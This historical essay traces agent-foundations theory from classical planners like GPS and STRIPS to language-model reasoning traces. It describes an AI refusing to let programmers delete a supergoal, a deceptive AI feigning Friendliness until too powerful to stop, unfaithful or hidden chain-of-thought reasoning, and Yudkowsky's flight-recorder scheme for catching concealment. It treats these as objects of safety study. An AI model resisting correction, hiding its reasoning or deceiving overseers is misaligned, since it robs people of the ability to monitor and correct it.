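# Whether agent-foundations theory abandoned the explicit-planner picture of AI

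## Agent foundations, planners and reasoning traces

Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical theory of goals, belief and choice in advanced artificial agents. It is associated chiefly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers spent roughly two decades thinking about machines far more capable than any that existed. Much of their work concerns ideal agents, which choose perfectly by some standard, and it doesn't specify what form such an agent's thoughts would take. Language models, the first widely capable AI systems, turned out to deliberate in readable prose. Given a hard problem, today's models can write pages before they answer, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting over.

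Classical AI, the research tradition that began in the 1950s, had a picture of machine thought that looks closer to readable deliberation, at least on the surface. The standard early example is the General Problem Solver, a program of 1957. It was an explicit planner, meaning a system that stores a goal, searches step by step for a way to reach it, and stores the resulting plan, all in a form that people can read. Alignment theorists, who study how to make advanced AI pursue what people intend, knew this picture but later worked mostly with more abstract ones. This raises the question of whether they gave up something that would have helped them predict readable deliberation.

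### What agent foundations studies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* while both worked at MIRI. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the problems they thought ready for work concerned the first question. One was how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Another was decision theory, the study of ideal procedures for choosing. The other two were logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about statements one has not had time to prove or disprove, and what they called Vingean reflection, which concerns how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself.

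Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized method that lays out the tree of every possible move and reply, then works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best move. No computer can build the full tree, but engineers can use the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. Shannon's method is a plain case of searching through possible steps, so their choice of model fits poorly with the claim that they had given up on planners.

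They also explained that they stayed abstract because nobody in 2014 had a working design for a smarter-than-human machine. They looked instead for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. Such problems cannot depend much on whether the machine thinks in logic, numbers or English. Some of the theory's omissions about the form of thought were therefore deliberate, not failed forecasts.

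### MIRI and the name

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Accounts of its early years differ a little. MIRI (2025) says its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed the institute's work, understood that it made technical research its primary focus only in 2013, after several years of mostly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute's own announcement from that year fits Open Philanthropy's account better, because MIRI (2013) explained its new name partly by "our shifting priorities toward more technical research".

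The label "agent foundations" came later still. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented Soares and Fallenstein's paper under a different title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016, MIRI added a note giving the present title and explaining that it needed to distinguish this agenda from a second one it was starting. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the second agenda, surveying eight research areas concerning systems that learn.

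Two texts important to this question, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), are more than a decade older than the name "agent foundations". They are precursors of the field and contain detailed proposals about how a mind might work that the later mathematics does not repeat.

MIRI (2024) announced in June of that year that its Agent Foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. AI was advancing quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Their concern about timing leaves open whether the theory was right. MIRI now works mainly on public warnings and governance and does a small amount of technical alignment research. The field is small but still active. Iliad's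 *Announcing*, a call for applications to the third Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, gave a planned attendance of about 35 and listed decision theory, causality and bounded optimality (how well an agent can do with limited computing power) among the topics.

### Agents, goals, plans and utility

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, and a plan is a series of steps, worked out in advance, meant to achieve it. A delivery robot might have the goal of having a parcel in room 12 and a plan to fetch the parcel, take the lift and enter the room.

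Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 moved value from an external quantity, typically money, to an internal one, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it an axiomatic framework in 1944. An agent can compare gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of an outcome with utility 10, and otherwise utility 0, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it beats a certain outcome with utility 4. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices have the highest expected utility under some fixed utility function.

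That definition concerns only the agent's choices. The agent may store a list of steps, look up answers in a giant table, or use a method nobody has thought of, and it still counts as a maximizer if its choices are the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* recounts that some early AI researchers wanted to emulate human thought, but the field settled on a similarly external standard of rationality that measures a machine's intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. An explicit planner can meet this standard, and so can a machine that contains nothing anyone would call a plan. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is the extreme case of this approach, and no computer can run it.

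### Language models that write before they answer

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. It writes a paragraph by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

Each prediction passes through a fixed number of processing stages called layers. Astral Codex Ten's September 2026 essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number at around 100 in leading models and explains how they handle questions that need more. The model writes an intermediate result onto a scratchpad, runs again with the scratchpad as part of its input, and repeats until it reaches an answer. The scratchpad text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Companies usually keep it separate from the answer, partly because it can run to hundreds of pages.

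Here is an invented trace, much shorter than real ones, for a user who wants to know which train to catch:

> The meeting in York starts at 11:00 and the walk from the station takes 20 minutes, so I need to arrive by 10:40.
> The 9:15 train gets in at 10:50, which is too late.
> The 8:45 gets in at 10:20, so the answer is the 8:45.

A reader can find a goal in these lines, an option tried and rejected, and a chosen step. A classical planner would have stored the same content as symbols in fixed slots, with the goal in one and the steps in another, and its program would have read those slots to act. A language model has no such slots, only text and the numbers it computes from text.

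Researchers first got such traces by prompting models to work step by step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) dates this technique to Wei and colleagues in 2022 and describes how developers soon brought it into training. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write a trace before it answers. According to IEEE Spectrum, developers had models produce chains of thought and rewarded those that led to the best final answers, and in the process the models learned to break problems into simpler tasks and correct earlier steps.

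A readable reasoning trace is not necessarily a reliable one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reasoning models which had used a hint from the prompt mentioned it in the trace less than half the time. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks inside models for information that they may use while deliberating but never write down. Traces may also become less informative. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better basic text prediction and some changes of architecture let models reason more without any written trace, and the company expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. The statement that AI deliberates in readable prose therefore fairly describes the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, but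 may not describe any others.

### The historical question and the causal question

The suspicion that theorists threw something useful away combines a historical claim, that the theory dropped the explicit planner, with a causal claim, that dropping it left the theorists with less foresight. The historical claim can be true even if the causal one is false.

The historical claim is vaguer than it looks, because a planner can enter a theory in several ways. A theorist may propose to build one, may predict that advanced AI will contain goals and plans whoever builds it, or may only analyse planners, with no view on whether real systems will resemble them. Someone who no longer proposes to build a planner may well still expect advanced AI to contain goals and plans.

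*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was concerned with machines that had reached the point of "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided general intelligence into five levels, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A reader, Emil Gilliam, then pointed out that this view of AI looked a lot like Yudkowsky's view of the human mind.

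In the essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recounts how he lost his attachment to human-like designs. The change was prompted by an unfinished science fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. Human intelligence and natural selection also steer events towards a small set of outcomes, and from these three cases he drew the general notion of an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He came to distrust the word "goal" as "a mentalistic object" that invites people to imagine an agent with desires.

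The same essay, however, still describes this kind of AI as having the working parts of a planner under other names. It has a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function over those outcomes, though the essay mentions neither a stored list of steps nor contents that a person could read. The essay is a memoir, and its author admits to being unsure of the order of events, so it is better evidence of how he came to see the change than of when each part of the older picture was dropped. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein still worried about machines that would "execute plans" beyond their programmers' imagination. Agent foundations clearly stopped using the human mind as a starting point, but it is much less clear whether it also abandoned planning.

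The causal claim depends on what theorists would have expected if they had kept the planner at the centre of their work. They would have expected machines to reason in English only if the planner picture pointed towards ordinary language, but the plans of classical AI were in formal symbols. *The Specter Of Neuralese* attributes the models' skill at written reasoning partly to the human reasoning in their training data, which someone could overlook with or without planners in mind. The surprise also extended beyond MIRI. Kanishk Gandhi, a computer-science graduate student at Stanford, told IEEE Spectrum that it was a surprise how well chain-of-thought prompting worked.

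None of this settles the matter, because a theory can also keep researchers from foreseeing something by drawing their attention elsewhere. People who study ideal decision-makers have little reason to ask what a limited machine would write down while working out an answer, and they might not notice the question even when evidence for it was available.

### Timeline

- 1957: Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon create the General Problem Solver.
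- 1971: Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson publish STRIPS, a planning program for a robot.
- 2000: The Singularity Institute opens. Marcus Hutter describes AIXI.
- 15 June 2001: Yudkowsky launches version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2002: Yudkowsky circulates *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.
- 2008: Yudkowsky publishes a series of blog essays on optimization processes.
- November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spend a week on what MIRI (2013) later calls its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection.
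- January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- December 2014: MIRI releases Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda.
- July 2016: MIRI announces the agenda's new title, which contains the words "agent foundations".
- 2019: Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduce the term mesa-optimizer, for a trained model that itself runs an internal search for outputs that score well on an objective.
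- 2022: Jason Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting.
- June 2024: The Agent Foundations team leaves MIRI.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.
- July 2025: Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable traces an opportunity for AI safety and warn that it may be fragile.
- March 2026: Carnegie Mellon University is the venue for the third Agent Foundations conference.
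- September 2026: OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra sets off a debate, which Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, takes up, over whether its design hides part of its reasoning.
- November 2026: OpenAI publishes its study of what makes traces easier or harder to monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate the visibility of a trace from its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the computation behind the answer.

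## The explicit planner in classical AI

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) around a method they called means-ends analysis. The program finds a difference between the current state of a problem and the goal. It then picks an operator (an action whose effects it has stored) that tends to reduce that difference. If the conditions for using the operator don't yet hold, the program makes meeting them a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

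Newell and Simon's own example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows he needs one, so his first step toward getting his son to school is to phone the shop.

*Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reproduces part of the program's flow chart, which has three kinds of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. An "object" is any expression the program works on, such as a formula in logic. For a transform goal, the program compares the two objects and, if they differ, sets a reduce goal. It then selects a suitable operator and sets a goal to apply it. If the object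 has the wrong form for the operator, the program sets another reduce goal to fix it. Otherwise, it applies the operator to produce a new object. The program then compares the result with its target again. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), a 30-page account, is dated 30 December 1958.

The method was general, but for each new subject a person had to supply the objects, the operators and a table showing which operators affected which differences.

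### A robot, a box and two rooms

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, applied means-ends analysis to a real robot, Shakey. It represented the robot's world as a list of logical statements, such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1) for "the robot is in room R1" (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). A goal was another such statement. A theorem prover tried to derive the goal from the list. When it failed, the unfinished proof served as the "difference", and STRIPS looked for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue. Programmers therefore no longer had to write a table of differences by hand, as they had for GPS.

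Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small example. The robot is in room R1, a box called BOX1 is in room R2, and door D1 joins the two rooms. (Their drawing has a third room, which the solution never uses.) The goal is that some box be in R1. STRIPS has two operators:

| | GOTHRU: go through a door | PUSHTHRU: push an object through a door |
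| --- | --- | --- |
| Preconditions | The robot is in the first room; the door joins it to the second | The robot and the object are both in the first room; the door joins it to the second |
| Deletions | The robot's old location | The old locations of the robot and the object |
| Additions | The robot is in the second room | The robot and the object are in the second room |

The search then runs as follows.

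1. STRIPS attempts to prove the goal from the initial list and fails, because the only box is in R2. The proof could continue if the list contained INROOM(BOX1, R1).
2. PUSHTHRU can add that statement. Its preconditions become a subgoal: the robot and the box must be in the same room, and a door must lead from there to R1.
3. This proof fails too. The box is in R2 and D1 leads to R1, so the only missing statement is INROOM(ROBOT, R2). GOTHRU can add it, and its preconditions become the next subgoal: the robot must be in a room with a door to R2.
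4. The robot is in such a room already. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to its list, deleting INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and adding INROOM(ROBOT, R2). The real robot has not moved.
5. The subgoal from step 2 now holds, so STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU. This deletes the statements that put the robot and the box in R2 and adds statements that put them in R1.
6. The goal follows from the new list, and the search ends.

The finished plan has two lines:

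```
GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
```

STRIPS searched backwards from the goal until it reached an action the robot could already perform, so it found the final action, the push, first.

The deletion and addition lists also dealt with the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit statements that, for instance, objects stay where they are when the robot moves. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed to name only what each operator changes and assume that the rest stays true. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their solution "vague and flawed". They also noted that the program assumed one action at a time, each effectively instantaneous, in a world where nothing else changed. Most research on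 automatic planning nevertheless used their framework for many years.

### How the stored plan drove the robot

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, a second program that carried out the plans. STRIPS gave PLANEX the reason for each step along with the steps themselves, by storing each plan in a table that recorded what every step added and marked the statements that later steps relied on. In the box example, INROOM(ROBOT, R2) is marked because the push depends on it.

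PLANEX used those reasons when a plan went wrong. After each action, it checked whether the goal held. If not, it checked whether the conditions for the last step held, then the conditions for the last two steps, and so on back to the beginning. If the robot loses the box in the doorway and arrives in R1 alone, the conditions for the push no longer hold, but those for the whole plan do, so PLANEX starts again from the first line. If somebody had carried the robot into R2 beforehand, PLANEX would have skipped the first line and started with the push.

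People could find mistakes in these plans by reading them. In one of the 1971 tests, the robot had to turn on a light switch that was out of reach. The plan sent it to a box, had it climb on, climb off again, push the box to the switch, climb on once more and turn on the light. The first climb is useless, and anyone who reads the six steps can see it. (The real Shakey couldn't climb boxes or work switches. The test was of the planning alone.)

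They were reading a formal notation, however. The 1972 paper prints an English sentence under the name of each operator, but those sentences were for human readers, and the theorem prover worked on the formulas. The readable names were also for people, since STRIPS would have found the same plan if INROOM had been called G0047. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in 1976 that such names tempted his colleagues to credit programs with more understanding than they had, and Yudkowsky later raised a similar objection to classical AI.

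### People thinking aloud

GPS was also a theory of how people think. Newell and Simon gave college students exercises in symbolic logic, presented as a game of rewriting strings of symbols by twelve rules, and recorded them as they talked through their attempts. They then ran GPS on the same exercises and compared its trace, a printed list of the goals it had set and the rules it had tried, with the transcript.

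Their 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, follows a student who had to turn (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q·P). The student considered rule 8, which keeps one half of an expression and drops the other, but rejected it because it would lose either the P or the Q. He then looked for a way to remove the "horseshoes" (the ⊃ signs) and settled on rule 6. GPS also tried rule 8 first, rejected both halves because each lacked a letter in the target, and moved on to rule 6. But the student changed both halves of the expression together, while GPS changed them one at a time, and nothing in the program corresponded to his going back over an earlier decision.

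Newell and Simon took the match as evidence that GPS was a good first approximation to a theory of some human problem solving, and that rules definite and simple enough to write as a program could account for what a person does when left to think freely. The match is weaker evidence than it may sound, because they had developed the program partly by studying such transcripts. Agreement with more of them was therefore not a fully novel prediction, meaning a consequence that played no part in building the theory. The match also depended on someone's judgment that a remark about getting rid of a horseshoe and a printed goal of changing a connective were the same step.

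Still, this is the oldest link between machine planning and verbal deliberation. It gave researchers a reason to believe that what people say while solving a problem contains a usable record of their search, including their goals, the options they tried and their reasons for dropping them. The resemblance also influenced design. In their 1970 note, Nilsson and Fikes suggested letting STRIPS insert a made-up operator wherever it had not yet solved part of a plan, and compared this to a person who decides not to worry about a subproblem until it comes up.

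Researchers inferred the structure of a program from human words, though, and the program did not work in those words. GPS's trace looked a little like English because its programmers had given each kind of goal an English label. The comparison gave no reason to think that a machine could solve the problem by continuing the student's monologue. Researchers have since compared language models' traces with human transcripts too, but both of those are prose.

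### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) later made a much broader claim about what they called physical symbol systems. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. INROOM(BOX1, R2) designates a fact about the box because the robot uses the expression to act in ways that depend on that fact. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process, as PLANEX does with GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2).

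The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology and stressed that it was an empirical claim that might be false. The textbook notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* list the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Terry Winograd among the hypothesis's critics.

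The hypothesis requires less than STRIPS provides. A system can satisfy the definition without making plans, and its expressions need not be readable by people, because Newell and Simon did not restrict "symbol" to the symbols that people use. Language models are a hard case for the hypothesis. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) contrast them with SOAR, a later program in Newell's tradition that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. A language model represents information as vectors (lists of numbers), and its design does not explicitly reward internal symbols. Yet Keller and Eisenmann also report that models as early as GPT-3 solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble symbolic reasoning.

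### Four marks of an explicit planner

STRIPS, with PLANEX to carry out its plans, has all four marks of an explicit planner. It stores a goal, which is the formula it tries to prove, and a plan, which guides what the robot does. It searches by setting subgoals and testing operators, and people can read its contents. GPS has the same four marks, though its plan is a sequence of rule applications instead of a robot's route. Simpler machines can easily have some of these marks without the others.

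| System | Stored goal | Stored plan | Step-by-step search | Readable contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIPS with PLANEX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | A set temperature | No | No | Yes, on the dial |
| Chess program | A rule for scoring positions | A best line of play, usually short-lived | Yes | The moves, but not always the scoring |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | Only if it is small |

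A thermostat has something like a goal but does no planning. It compares two temperatures and flips a switch. A typical chess program searches far more than STRIPS did, and it can print the line of play it currently ranks highest. But it seldom follows that line as a plan, because it searches again after each reply by its opponent. Whether it stores a goal depends partly on what counts as storing one, since the aim of winning may exist only as a formula that gives better positions higher scores.

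The lookup table is the most awkward case. With two rooms, one robot and one box, there are four possible situations, and an engineer can write down what to do in each:

- Robot in R1, box in R2: go through D1.
- Robot in R2, box in R2: push the box through D1.
- Robot in R1, box in R1: stop.
- Robot in R2, box in R1: stop.

A robot that runs on this table fetches the box as Shakey would and recovers as well if it drops the box on the way, so an observer could not tell from behavior alone which robot was the planner. The table-driven robot stores no goal or sequence of steps. It never searches, because the engineer did the searching when writing the table.

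Shakey is the standard example of an explicit planner, but a good deal of its competent behaviour involved no planning. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes five levels of control, with STRIPS on the fourth. STRIPS drew on a level of ready-made routines for jobs such as pushing and going somewhere, each run from a table with its own error correction. The reports compare these routines to instincts.

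### The turn to rational agents

In the 1990s mainstream AI adopted a definition of its subject that covers both robots. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, presented the field as building rational agents, meaning machines that meet the external standard of rationality described earlier. The book still taught planning at length, but as one of several ways to build such an agent.

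This also weakened the link between AI and human thought. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, distinguish AI as engineering, which aims to create intelligent machines, from AI as an empirical science that models human intelligence. Newell and Simon had done both with one program. An engineer who judges a machine by its actions has little need for its trace to match a student's monologue, so there is less reason to collect the monologues.

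The change was more gradual than the date of a textbook suggests. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) held that AI had rested on an ideal of perfect rationality since its inception. They wanted to replace that ideal because no real machine can meet it, which had opened a wide gap between the field's theory and its practice. Russell's 1997 essay *Rationality and Intelligence* sets out the alternatives. A machine with calculative rationality would eventually arrive at the best choice, but perhaps too late for it to be useful. A machine with metalevel rationality chooses well which computations to spend time on. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* as having the best possible program for a given machine and class of environments, given that the world changes while the machine computes.

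Alignment theorists who described agents by their choices were thus using the standard vocabulary of AI, so MIRI's habits can't be the whole explanation for the move away from planners. If this abstraction reduced the theorists' foresight, it may have reduced mainstream researchers' foresight too, though they at least kept building planners. Bounded optimality brought the machine's internals back into the theory, since it ranks whole programs and not just choices. But it leaves open what the best program looks like. For a slow machine in a room where things keep moving, it might be a lookup table instead of a planner, since STRIPS needed 113 seconds of computing time to work out how to switch on the light.

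## Goals, subgoals and inner speech in the first Friendly AI designs

In 2001 and 2002, while mainstream AI already judged machines by their choices, Yudkowsky was still trying to work out what should happen inside them. *Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about an AI's goals, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is about its thinking. They have a lot in common with STRIPS, including subgoals and chains of steps worked out backwards. But Yudkowsky treated subgoals as a convenience and planning as one mental activity among several, and he had a very low opinion of classical AI's readable symbols.

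### How goals pass value to subgoals

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for machines that benefit people and do not harm them. His design distinguishes supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts they will lead to something else. For example, getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of doing one's job. In a Friendly AI, Friendliness is the supergoal, and everything else the AI pursues, including its own survival, is a subgoal of it.

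Value, which he calls desirability, flows backwards along the AI's predictions. If the AI values A and predicts that E will lead to A, it also values E, but only as long as it still values A and believes the prediction.

In his worked example, a mind rates outcome A at 23.75 and not-A at 8.94, so it chooses A. The advantage of A is 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81. Anything that might bring A about gets its desirability from this difference, not from the full 23.75. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

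Suppose A is getting to work and E is catching a bus that arrives 83% of the time. A day at home is still worth 8.94, so the bus is worth only the improvement it makes likely. The calculation also assumes there is no other way to get to work. If a neighbour's offer of a lift already gave a 50% chance of getting there, the bus would add only 33 percentage points and be worth 0.33 × 14.81 = 4.89. Yudkowsky explained the subtraction a year later. If doing something and not doing it lead to the same result, the AI can be more confident of the result but has no reason to prefer either.

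The numbers also change as the AI learns. Let B be one of the goals that A serves, such as getting paid. In the example, B's desirability changes to 10, which lowers A from 23.75 to 19. The advantage of A shrinks to 10.06 and E drops to 8.35, so the AI values the bus less without anyone having to tell it to.

STRIPS had no such numbers. Getting the robot into room R2 was either a subgoal or it wasn't, and the program had no way to calculate that the trip was hardly worth making. In other ways the two designs are closely similar. PLANEX kept a record of which later steps relied on each result, and Yudkowsky's network records the same kind of dependence along with its strength.

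### Subgoals as a shortcut

Yudkowsky drew the example as a diagram of labelled boxes joined by lines, and he evidently expected readers to take it for a classical planner. In a note above it, he told them not to worry about "the classical-AI look". The box marked "Goal B" need not correspond to any data structure in the machine, because the actual goal might be "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". He said the diagram resembled the AI's thoughts in the way a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. So even in the most planner-like pages he wrote, he did not promise that anyone could inspect the machine and identify its goals.

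He went further with subgoals, which he described as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals". A cache stores results so that a computer doesn't have to work them out again. Once the AI has decided that it should be at the bus stop by eight, it can plan breakfast around that without thinking again about the job, the salary and what the salary is for.

With enough computing power, he argued, the AI would not need subgoals. It could predict how well each possible action would fulfill its supergoals and choose the best one. He said a well-designed goal system should regard itself as approximating this ideal. The ideal is effectively an expected-utility maximizer, and it predates MIRI's technical agenda by more than a decade.

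Subgoals greatly reduce the number of possibilities a mind has to consider. Without them, a mind that faces ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to consider. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It didn't divide the game into subgoals, but it couldn't follow every line to a win or a loss, so it still had to score positions by counting pieces, which matter in chess only as a proxy for winning.

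Under this ideal, the AI still has supergoals and still predicts the results of its actions, so more of the planner remains than it might seem. In 2001, Yudkowsky said that results are what ultimately matter, and that a machine which always chose the alphabetically first option would be acceptable if it somehow stayed Friendly. But he added that, as far as anyone knows, a mind can only behave coherently by modelling the world and the effects of its actions.

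He also noticed that people can act as if they had a subgoal without having one. Someone who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early may do it from habit, even on days when it looks like a waste of time. The habit pays off in the long run because losing half an hour is much less bad than missing a flight. An analyst could describe leaving early as a subgoal of catching the plane, but nothing in the traveller's head has to correspond to that description.

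### Changing the supergoal

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop its programmers from changing them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete one. The AI refuses because, if it allowed the deletion, its future self would pursue only two of its three present goals.

To fix this, he proposed storing the supergoals as hypotheses. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a best guess about something outside itself, as it does with its beliefs about traffic. A programmer's correction would then count as evidence about what Friendliness is, and the AI would have no motive to resist it.

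Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose blurb at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* praised it, doubted that such a goal would last. In a mailing-list post, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), he worried about an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. If one rewrite made the AI slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that worse judgment to guide the next rewrite, and the errors might build up. Goertzel gave no figures, but if each rewrite kept 99% of what remained of the original concept, a hundred rewrites would leave about 37% of it.

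Treating Friendliness as a hypothesis helps only if the AI can still weigh the evidence about it properly, and Goertzel expected that ability to decay. He also didn't think programmers could solve the problem by adding a goal of never changing the concept. A concept gets its meaning from its connections to all the others, so the part of the program labelled "Friendliness" could look the same while its meaning changed. The best protection he could suggest was constant contact with friendly people, since humans keep their concepts consistent by talking to each other.

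In a longer essay that May, Goertzel (2002) criticized the order of the goals. He believed that minds naturally settle into what he called a dual network, in which more abstract concepts control the more concrete ones below them. "Be good to humans" is rather specific for a top-level goal in such a network. He thought an AI that rewrote itself would sooner or later reorganize its values to fit this structure, and Friendliness might not survive the change. He proposed putting very general values at the top, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones, partly because programmers can define these mathematically, whereas the AI would have to learn about life and happiness from its teachers.

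Goertzel admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis, and he called the whole essay speculation. I put more weight on the drift argument, which doesn't depend on a special theory of mind. Neither argument is an objection to planners. Goertzel's own system, Novamente, also had goals and subgoals, and he could make it imitate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by adjusting its settings.

### Recording what an AI thinks

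In a comic dialogue, Yudkowsky has a programmer tell a series of AIs to love their mommy and daddy. The first takes this as an order to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and starts doing so. A later one understands that its orders may be mistaken, but has already converted the Midwest by the time the programmer objects. Before acting, the last one reasons in a few sentences of ordinary English that it has been wrong about its goals before, and that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than destroying the Midwest by accident. It then asks the programmer what he meant.

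This is a joke with a serious point about goals, and Yudkowsky was not forecasting that AIs would think in English. It does look much like a modern reasoning trace, with readable deliberation followed by an answer. But when he discussed the practical problem of finding out what an AI is thinking, he assumed that somebody would have to translate its thoughts.

The problem was deception. If a highly intelligent AI's goals went wrong, it would probably realize that its programmers were now its opponents. Its best move would be to keep acting Friendly until it was too powerful to stop.

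Yudkowsky's answer was a flight recorder, which would record every input to the AI and the clock tick at which it arrived. If the hardware is fully deterministic, the programmers can later use this record to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment in its past, and search for the moment when it first thought something like "I shall now obscure my intentions". An AI that hides its thoughts would then have to fool every tool that people may ever invent, not only the ones they have at the time.

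Replaying the AI's whole life would take as much computing as running it the first time, and people would have to develop the inspection tools without any help from the AI. Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could do this.

He therefore suggested a "poor man's flight recorder". While the AI is still Friendly, its programmers teach it that hiding its thoughts is wrong, and it helps them to build a subsystem that automatically summarizes its thoughts in readable form. The subsystem writes the summaries to a record that nobody can alter. If the AI ever starts to think about hiding something, that thought should already be in the record. Yudkowsky set three conditions for this to work:

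- The wish to hide something must show up at the level of thought that the subsystem records.
- A person reading the record with trusted tools must be able to recognize it as a wish to hide something.
- The subsystem must record the wish before the AI can plan the concealment and carry it out.

Any of these could fail. The AI might start hiding things through a process too low-level for the log to record, or the summary might be so bland that no reader would notice. He judged the low-effort version "better than nothing".

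Yudkowsky already wanted a readable record of machine thought in 2001, some twenty years before MIRI launched its Visible Thoughts Project, and he had considered how such a record could mislead. In his proposal, the AI thinks in what he called "symbol-activation structures", and a separate part of the system describes them for human readers. Switching that part off would not change how the AI thinks, whereas a language model reads its own scratchpad as it works.

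### Thoughts and deliberation

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* starts from inner speech. Yudkowsky thought that the process people notice in themselves as a stream of silent sentences, which he called deliberation, was responsible for most of human intelligence. He expected it to be even more central in an AI than in humans.

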